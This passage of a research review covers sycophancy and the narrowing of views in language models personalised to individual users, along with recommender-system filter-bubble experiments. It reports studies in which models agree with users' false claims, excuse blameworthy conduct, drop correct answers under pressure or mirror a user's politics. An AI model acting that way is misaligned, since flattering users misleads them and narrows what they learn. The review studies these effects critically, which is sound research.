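These effects would probably differ in size in everyday use. The messages were designed to elicit inappropriate answers, and invented people express their preferences more plainly than real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in every model. Their AI grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of a separate set of 299 answers, and all 24 disagreements were answers that only the grader marked as inappropriate. The overall rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, but the comparisons between conditions should be more reliable.

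### Evidence from real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday conversations between 38 students at US colleges and a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. The students asked 90 questions each on average. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any context.

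Agreement sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user more, is distinct from perspective sycophancy, in which it mirrors the user's viewpoint. For example, a model can describe a news story in a way that mirrors the user's politics without endorsing anything the user has said.

The test of agreement used ten posts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all on the poster's part.

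| Model | Found no fault, without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, the share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT 5.1 hardly changed with either kind of context, so the effect isn't inevitable.

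The profile may not be the only cause of the large increases. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after reading synthetic conversations unrelated to the student: GPT 4.1 Mini by 5 points, Gemini by 9 and Llama by 15. These increases account for much of the effect of the real histories on those three models. Llama's figures are also less reliable, because it often produced gibberish when given long contexts, many of which the researchers had to exclude.

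*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* used 250 posts from the same forum and reached a different result. Adding a user profile made no consistent difference to how the nine models it tested assigned responsibility. The profiles were randomly chosen and came without any instruction about how to use them, so the result fits the suspicion that the instruction causes much of the effect.

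The same study found less independence when models had to defend a position in a debate. When the user disagreed, the personalised answer was more open to the user's view in 73% of comparisons. In ten-round debates, a profile alone didn't make the one model tested abandon its position significantly more often. Rebuttals that drew on the user's supposed personal experience did, multiplying the odds that it would abandon its position by about 2.4. Some of these changes may not have been mistakes, since personal experience is sometimes relevant evidence.

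To measure mirroring, Jain and colleagues had GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. These explanations weren't necessarily wrong, since the model was free to choose which policy to explain. The result is therefore better evidence about which ideas a user reads about than about whether the model's verdicts depend on the user.

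Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found similar mirroring in ChatGPT. They used its memory feature or custom instructions to give it four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when answering the "Republican" user, and "democracy" and "global" more often when answering the "Democratic" user. The study shows that ChatGPT can carry an inferred political leaning into new subjects, but eight questions and two stereotyped users are too narrow a test to show how often it does so. The answers may also differ in emphasis without differing in factual content.

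*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. It tests systems that store and retrieve facts about their users, using 1,700 items written for 20 users. Models scored 26% to 61% lower overall with this memory than without it, but over half of the items test whether a model keeps repeating the same personal details, which has little to do with judgement.

The 100 items on false factual claims are more relevant. On a scale where 100 means fully resisting the user's error, four models scored between 81 and 92 without memory and between 38 and 62 with it. They did about as badly on moral and social dilemmas, which tested whether they would automatically take the user's side. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave more than twice as much attention to stored memories as to the question, even after adjusting for length. However, they wrote the items around each user's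 profile to invite agreement. They also didn't test the models with a stranger's memories, so their results can't separate the effect of knowing this particular user from the effect of having any personal material in the prompt.

### Would training do more than context?

All of these studies changed what the model reads without changing its weights. Training on a person's feedback could do more damage. A profile's influence fades as a conversation grows. In SycoDrift, the extra agreement it caused fell from 7.0 points to 3.9 after 32,000 tokens of technical material. A trained adapter, however, applies to every word the model writes, however long the conversation. Feedback also directly rewards responses the person approves of, whereas a profile only describes the person.

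Third, training can teach a broader habit than its examples justify. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. A user who is usually right and rewards the model for saying so could have the same effect without ever rewarding a false statement.

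There are also good reasons to expect less damage. One person's few ratings usually change only a small part of the system, and they may never reveal the user's profession or politics as clearly as a profile does. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, inappropriate agreement rose by only about two points, far less than with a matching profile. Some users will also reward the model for correcting them.

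Developers can also train a model directly for independent judgement. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each question with a copy in which the user says they like a wrong answer, then trains the model to answer the copy as it answered the original. A developer could add such pairs to the training data from each user's feedback.

A short training run on a few dozen ratings will probably do less harm than a matching profile, but years of training on feedback from someone who reliably rewards agreement could well do more.

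Researchers could use the SycoDrift design to find out why a model agrees with a user more after training on that user's feedback. They would send each user's test messages to the base model and to the same model with each of three adapters: the user's own, a stranger's, and one trained on neutral technical text. If only the user's own adapter raised agreement, the model would have learned something about that person's beliefs. If a stranger's adapter raised it equally, the cause would more likely be a general habit of pleasing people. If the neutral adapter raised it too, that would suggest a side effect of fine-tuning.

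### The cost of correcting too far

An obvious response is to train models to hold their ground, but this can make them ignore good corrections. Ma and colleagues measured both sides of the problem with two rates:

$$\text{unsupported yielding} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{correct first answers}}$$

$$\text{rational updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

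To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. To provide evidence, the user supplied a note that supported the right answer. A good model would rarely yield to the pressure and would usually update on the evidence. Before any intervention, four small open models yielded to pressure between 17% and 74% of the time on average across four datasets, and updated on evidence between 54% and 64% of the time.

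The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. Three of the four models yielded less on all four datasets, but in nine of those 12 cases they also updated less in at least one version of the evidence test. The loss was three points or less in three of the nine. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 points less often on a fact-checking dataset but also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely yielded before, and the training made it yield more often.

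Training on both goals together helped, but in seven of 16 cases the models did not improve on both. This may be because changing how readily a model yields tends to change how readily it updates, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues found that many of the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to yielding also contribute to updating.

The notes in this experiment always supported the right answer, so a model that followed every note would have had a perfect updating rate. Some of the drop in updating might therefore be appropriate caution, but caution can hardly explain a drop of around 50 points when the evidence is good.

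*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions. This result is hard to interpret because the users only said what they thought the answer was and that they weren't sure. A model that is confident in its own answer has little reason to change it in response, even if the user is right. Rejecting the suggestion is clearly a mistake only if the model was also unsure.

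The trade-off also appears in much stronger models. Shapira and colleagues tested how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half the suggestions corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus would score better on an ordinary sycophancy test. But Opus followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

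They argue that deferring to a user's false claim is mostly an exaggerated form of a useful ability to learn from the conversation. They found that a user's false claim swayed models about equally whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models weren't seeking approval at that moment, although earlier training on approval could still have created the habit. In two small open models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact.

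The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting correction may be partly due to how models are tested. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that it depends on how much a model may write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake. Tests that demand a short answer, or switch reasoning off, may therefore make the trade-off look larger than it needs to be.

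Personalisation training may make a model give in too easily if its user enjoys being agreed with, or stick to its mistakes if its user admires firmness. A test that counts only how often the model gives in to its user would detect the first problem but count the second as an improvement.

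## What a narrower worldview is, and narrower than what

A model can give everyone the same conclusion and still show different people different parts of a debate. If a tenant and a landlord both ask about rent caps, it could give them the same estimate of the effect on rents, then offer the tenant only the arguments for caps and the landlord only the arguments against. Neither would read anything false, but each would miss positions that reasonable people hold.

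A model's "worldview" could mean the claims it treats as true, the positions it presents as defensible, or the subjects it brings up without being asked. Changes in the claims it treats as true are gains or losses in accuracy. The choice of subjects also matters, since an answer about moving to a city leaves a different impression if it focuses on crime rather than schools. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) studies which issues models raise, rather than their stance on a fixed list of issues. But every good answer omits most subjects, and it is hard to tell which omissions matter.

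A more practical definition of narrowing is therefore a fall in the range of defensible positions that a model presents to one user. By this definition, a model that stops treating "vaccines cause autism" as a serious possibility has not become narrower.

How much narrower a personal model's range of views is depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the same model before training on the user's feedback shows the effect of that training. Comparing it with a model tuned on pooled feedback shows what a user gives up by choosing the personal one. People probably care most about how it compares with the newspapers, friends and search results they would otherwise have relied on, but that comparison is the hardest to make. A personal model could be narrower than the untuned model and still broader than the one newspaper its user read before.

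### Counting the positions a user sees

The "Overton window" is the range of positions that a society considers reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every potentially reasonable answer in that window. One long answer can meet this definition if it sets out all the positions. A badly drawn window leads to false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same standing as a well-supported one.

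*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into two numbers. Let $O_H$ be the positions that people support or regard as defensible, and $O_M$ the positions in the model's answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Suppose there are four defensible positions on rent caps, and a model presents two of them and one position that isn't defensible. Its coverage is two out of four, or 50%, and its validity is two out of three, or 67%. A model could raise its coverage by listing more views, including baseless ones, but its validity would fall. Paraphrases of the same position must count as one. Both scores also depend on who compiled the list of defensible positions and how they settled their disagreements.

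Models have low coverage even without personalisation. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored eight models on 60 questions, with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. The average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), politically neutral models tended to score lower, so a neutral model doesn't necessarily cover a broad range of views.

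A model's coverage of views can fall further when it has information about its user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and reports that models covered fewer of these claims when the user's belief was revealed to them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured something similar for advice. They combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles, and pooled the answers to each request into a list of about 20 options. They marked which options would be useful to each user and calculated the share of those useful options that the model offered. This is fairer than counting all the options, because a retired person loses nothing if a model leaves out internships. Across 13 models,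 profiles and stored memories increased narrowing by an average of 41.7%.

Both studies personalised models through context rather than training, and options for solving a personal problem differ from positions in a dispute. The 41.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how training on one person's feedback would affect that person's view of the world. The method would work just as well on trained models, though.

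### One user's variety and everyone's variety

Personalisation can reduce the variety that each user sees without reducing the variety across all users. Suppose a question has two defensible viewpoints, A and B, and each answer gives only one of them. If a model gives A with probability $p$, the variety of its answers, measured as entropy in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With two viewpoints, A and B, the entropy of a model's answers is 0 bits if it always gives the same viewpoint and 1 bit if it gives both equally often. If all users share a model that gives each viewpoint half the time, each user sees 1 bit of variety, and there is no difference between users. If personal models replace it and give A 90% of the time to half the users and 10% of the time to the rest, half of all answers are still A, so the overall variety is still 1 bit. But each user sees only 0.47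 bits, and the other 0.53 bits are differences between users.

An evaluator who pooled everyone's answers would find no change, but a user would eventually notice one. After ten answers, a user of the shared model has a 99.8% chance of having seen both viewpoints, compared with 65% for a user of a personal model.

Entropy doesn't measure the range of views within a single answer, so a model that always sets out both viewpoints in the same answer would score 0 even though its user sees both. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) put disputed yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 five times each, before and after developers had tuned it for chat. The tuned model's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but they more often presented both sides. Entropy therefore suits answers that take one side, while coverage also works for answers that present both.

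### When the shared model is the narrow one

The shared model in the example keeps its full bit of variety only because its users are evenly split. Otherwise, the preference collapse described earlier favours the majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share $p$ of raters prefer an answer, the ideal tuned model gives it with probability proportional to

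$$\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is again the weight of the drift penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that start out equally likely, a 60–40 split among raters becomes 98% against 2%, which leaves far less variety than the personal models do:

| Model | How often users see viewpoint A | Variety one user sees (bits) | Variety across all users (bits) |
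|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, users split 50–50 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Personal, users split 50–50 | 90% for half, 10% for the rest | 0.47 | 1 |
| Shared, users split 60–40 | 98% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Personal, users split 60–40 | 90% for six in ten, 10% for the rest | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The table makes personal models look better than they are, because the same formula also applies to one person's choices. At $\beta = 0.1$, someone who chose A only about 55% of the time gets a model that gives A 90% of the time. Someone who chose A 80% of the time would see B about once in a million answers. Personal training therefore preserves minority viewpoints for the people who already hold them, but it may show those people almost nothing else.

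Developers could also fix the shared model directly. Slocum and colleagues split the drift penalty into two parts: one keeps the model close to its starting point, and the other rewards variety. With the right setting and a neutral starting model, a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in the answers. In practice they found that an intermediate setting worked best, because answers got worse when the reward for variety was very high.

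### How alike are the answers of shared models?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), more than 70 models answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82.

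Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using some of the original answers, they found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The share of all same-request pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high.

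So the models repeat themselves, but less than the first figures suggest. Nobody has compared them with people answering the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river, but many people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus.

Pooled preferences are also unlikely to be the main cause. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared a base version of Qwen3-14B with its fully tuned version. Ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base model and 3.6 for the tuned one. That comparison covers every stage of tuning at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four models after each stage. Answers were already very similar after training on written examples, and the preference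 tuning that followed made them only slightly more similar. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that the number of meaningfully different answers sometimes rose after preference tuning.

If most of the sameness comes from earlier stages, a personal model built on the same foundation will inherit it. Another of Fortier and colleagues' experiments suggests that a little personal data may even make it worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on just under 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors on the topic after training. When it used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not start using it. For time, it did so only after training on five to seven copies of the example. A few examples from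 one person may similarly strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than they add anything new.

### Do people's own essays become more alike?

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 27 used it to write much of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without the model. Lighter users' essays resembled those written without it.

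The participants decided how heavily to use the model, and someone with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. A second experiment avoids this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students' revisions changed the essays in various directions, while the models' revisions all moved them in a similar direction. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

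This is fairly good evidence that shared models make people's writing more alike. It is weaker evidence of narrowing, since an essay that takes no side may discuss more positions than one that does. The experiments also had no personalised model for comparison. The closest comparison is a simulation of writers' language, though not their opinions, in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026). Differences between the simulated writers shrank when everyone used the same model and recovered as the models became more personal.

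### People whose preferences are unusual

Pooled feedback serves some users much worse than others. In one of the datasets that Dong and colleagues used, a majority vote matched one simulated user's choices only 33% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Unsurprisingly, a personal reward model served this user better than the pooled one.

Jiang and colleagues collected ratings of each answer from 25 real people, and found that reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where the raters disagreed. This shows that current reward models handle contested answers badly, but personal reward models may not do better, since they predicted some PRISM users poorly.

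### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) makes the broadest argument for personalisation training in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Gârbacea argues that pooling raters' preferences fits a model to an average user who may not exist. Someone who likes careful caveats when most raters like direct answers gets a model that doesn't suit them, and someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets one that doesn't suit them on any of the three. Raters are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so pooling tends to impose their norms on everyone else.

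Gârbacea argues that personalisation would help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. It would also save people from repeatedly explaining what they want, and respect their right to decide what they value. Kirk, Vidgen and others had already listed autonomy as a benefit in 2023, along with efficiency and the inclusion of people whom a general model serves badly.

The claim that nobody would be worse off is too strong, because personalisation can reduce a model's safety and reasoning ability (the "personalisation tax"). The example of direct answers and caveats also shows that style is hard to separate from substance, since a caveat often indicates how far to trust a claim.

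Gârbacea answers several other objections. One is that most users are already satisfied with pooled models. Gârbacea replies that these users have never tried a good personal one. This is reasonable, but satisfaction with a personal model wouldn't prove much either, since people can be satisfied with a model that agrees with them too often. Another objection is that people's preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that this calls for better modelling that separates stable tastes from passing moods. That would be difficult with the handful of ratings most people supply.

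Gârbacea replies to the concern about manipulation that a pooled model also influences people, by making them more alike. As evidence, the paper cites a rise in neutral essays and attributes it to "prolonged model exposure", although each participant in that experiment wrote only one essay. The comparison also overlooks that a shared model's slant is the same for everyone, so journalists and researchers can find it and complain about it. If every user has a different model, an outsider would have to examine them one by one.

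### What people no longer have in common

The most serious harm may be the loss of common knowledge, meaning things that people know and can expect others to know. Gârbacea concedes that personal models could erode it, and proposes limits on personalisation and a requirement to show people diverse views. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the danger "epistemic fragmentation", in which people understand reality in conflicting ways and don't engage with each other's beliefs. *Filter Babel* (2026) argues that if AI generated or reshaped everything a person read and watched, people might keep the same words but lose the shared experiences that give those words their meaning.

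The example with two viewpoints shows how this could happen even if no viewpoint disappears. If two people each read ten answers, the chance that both people see both viewpoints is 99.6% with the evenly split shared model, but only 42% with the personal models. When that doesn't happen, at least one of them may hear an argument for the first time from someone who considers it obvious.

Two people who use the same model won't necessarily both learn both sides, though. If the model gives viewpoint A 98% of the time, the chance that both people have seen both viewpoints is only about 2%. They would have a lot in common, but most of it would be the majority's opinion.

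## Filter bubbles: the evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will click on, watch or buy. These systems have adapted to individual users for well over a decade, and researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people. Nobody appears to have run experiments of that size on language models trained on one person's feedback. Recommenders are therefore the best available guide to whether adapting to someone's past behaviour narrows what they see, and whether that changes what they think. They are an imperfect guide because they select things other people have made, while a language model writes its own answers.

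### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and people's own choices

A filter bubble is the reduced range of content a person sees when an algorithm selects content based on their past behaviour. The writer Eli Pariser introduced the term in 2011 because he worried that personalisation could keep people from seeing content that doesn't match their preferences.

Someone might read mostly left-wing posts for reasons other than a filter bubble. Their friends may all be left-wing and pass the same opinions around, which is an echo chamber. Or they may see plenty of right-wing posts and scroll past them, which researchers call selective exposure. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* separates filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure in this way. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, similarly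 treat a filter bubble as affecting an individual and an echo chamber as affecting a group, though they note that many studies use the terms interchangeably. In practice the causes reinforce each other, because an algorithm learns from what a person clicks on.

Pariser never defined filter bubbles in a measurable way, and researchers still disagree about whether they exist. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and concluded that they do. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) calls their existence contentious. It cites one study in which Facebook's ranking reduced people's exposure to conflicting views by 15%, and another in which recommendations led people to more varied news than they would have found alone. The 15% reduction counts as a filter bubble if the term means a feed tilted towards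 what a person already likes, but not if it means a feed that shuts out opposing views completely.

### Why different methods give different answers

In an audit, researchers create automated accounts, have them watch or click according to a fixed rule, and record what the platform recommends. This shows what the algorithm offers, but few real people behave like these accounts. Panel studies record what real people watch over many months, but usually not what the platform offered them or what they would have watched without it. Simulations let researchers control everything, but their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Field experiments change real people's feeds at random, which makes them the best way to measure effects on opinion. However, most are short, and people with different feeds can still influence each other.

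Studies also compare the algorithm with different baselines. Suppose partisan videos make up 5% of a platform's recommendations to a new account and 30% of its recommendations to a certain user, who would pick them 50% of the time without recommendations. The algorithm shows this user more partisan videos than it shows a new account, but fewer than the user would choose alone.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared YouTube's algorithm with users' own choices. The study used the real viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched far-right content to varying degrees. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos from the person's real history. The other three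 followed recommendations. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar beside the video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on the homepage longer.

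This is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm was not causing most partisan viewing in 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed it in 2019. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without an algorithm, because their real viewing histories probably included videos that YouTube had recommended. The experiment also measured how partisan the videos were, not how many viewpoints they covered, so it could not detect whether a moderate feed was also narrow.

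*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 runs, each with one automated account. Partisan accounts first spent up to a day watching Democratic or Republican videos, while neutral accounts skipped this step. Each account then watched TikTok's main feed for six days. Both kinds of partisan account received more content that matched their side than the neutral accounts did. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more matching content than Democratic ones, and observable measures of popularity did not explain the difference.

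The partisan accounts' feeds matched their side more closely as the election approached, but this doesn't show that any one user's feed narrowed over time, because the researchers started with fresh accounts every week. Within a run, the amount of political content jumped after the partisan videos and then declined, though it stayed well above the neutral accounts' level. The direction of the slant also varies between platforms. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* bases its conclusion on 360 automated accounts.

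Many older audits can't show whether recommender systems create filter bubbles, because they didn't account for users' histories. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that most of the studies it covered ignored personalisation, often just following recommendations from a starting video.

### Does a narrower feed change opinions?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for the four experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, which concerned gun control or the minimum wage, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four suggestions. Some participants saw two suggestions that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while the rest saw three that agreed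 and one that disagreed. Everyone watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average.

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering it by 12 points among conservatives. People's own preferences also affected their choices. With either set of suggestions, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than random choice would predict.

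Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so a large effect would probably have been detected. The starting video itself shifted moderates' opinions slightly when the suggestions were slanted.

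The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations become more extreme over time. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The sequences that became more extreme had no additional effect on participants' opinions.

These experiments didn't create a very strong bubble. The slant of the suggestions depended on the last video the person chose, not on their earlier choices. If someone chose at random, the chance of a video matching the starting side would be 75% at the first choice, 62.5% at the second and 53% by the fourth. Over the four choices, the average is about 12 points above an even split, which matches the figure Liu and colleagues give for random choice. A real recommender that used the person's history could maintain the slant. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or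 years of viewing, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

Experiments on Facebook lasted longer and changed people's real feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first reports what American users saw in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most of the content wasn't political, since civic content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

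The researchers, who included Meta employees, then demoted posts from like-minded sources for about half of 23,377 volunteers over three months around the 2020 election. Like-minded content fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Posts from the opposing side filled less than half of the gap, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, and politically mixed sources filled the rest.

Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of their eight main measures of attitudes, which included hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The participants also partly resisted the change to their feeds, engaging with a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them.

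In a related experiment published the same year, Guess and others replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

So an algorithm can substantially change the range of what people see without changing their opinions over a few months. This is reassuring about polarisation, but narrowing may still do harm, because someone can keep the same opinion about the minimum wage while becoming less aware of the reasons other people disagree. Liu and colleagues found a hint of such an effect. When they separately analysed the survey questions about how the minimum wage works, the slanted suggestions seemed to influence conservatives' understanding. However, they did this analysis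 after seeing the main results, and in the fourth experiment the sequences made no difference to how much people said they had learned. None of these experiments appears to have tested whether participants could still state the other side's arguments.

### Other ways a feed can change opinions

Removing an algorithm may have little effect on opinions that it has already changed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, and the experiment switched the algorithm on for half of that group.

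| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (points) | Effect of switching it off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that matter most to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

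All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect and about the smallest that the Facebook experiment could confidently have ruled out. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change in either direction.

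The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. After people had been switched to the algorithm, even their chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts, so much of its influence remains.

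Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and react differently to the same posts. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that this doesn't exclude differences in personality.

A filter bubble doesn't seem to explain this change in opinion. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4% and 54.2%. The algorithm therefore showed Democrats somewhat more from the other side. It favoured activists from each user's own side, but it raised the overall share of conservative posts for both groups.

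Feeds can also affect polarization through the hostile content they show. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hatred of the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. The posts moved down included calls for violence and rejections of bipartisan cooperation, according to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026).

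People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the researchers compare the shift to about three years of ordinary change in American polarisation. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps reconcile the mixed results of earlier experiments, because changing a feed's ideological balance often does little, while changing its hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also warns that the experiment took place at the most heated point of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

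The two experiments on X show that a feed can influence people without narrowing what they see. Researchers should therefore measure a personalised language model's range of views, overall slant and tone separately, since the model could present every position fairly often and still describe one in contemptuous terms.

### Narrower for each person and more alike overall

Filter bubbles and homogenisation, in which everyone sees the same things, sound like opposites. Anwar and colleagues show that they needn't be. Let $B$ be the variance between users (how far apart their average choices are) and $W$ the average variance within one user's choices. They define

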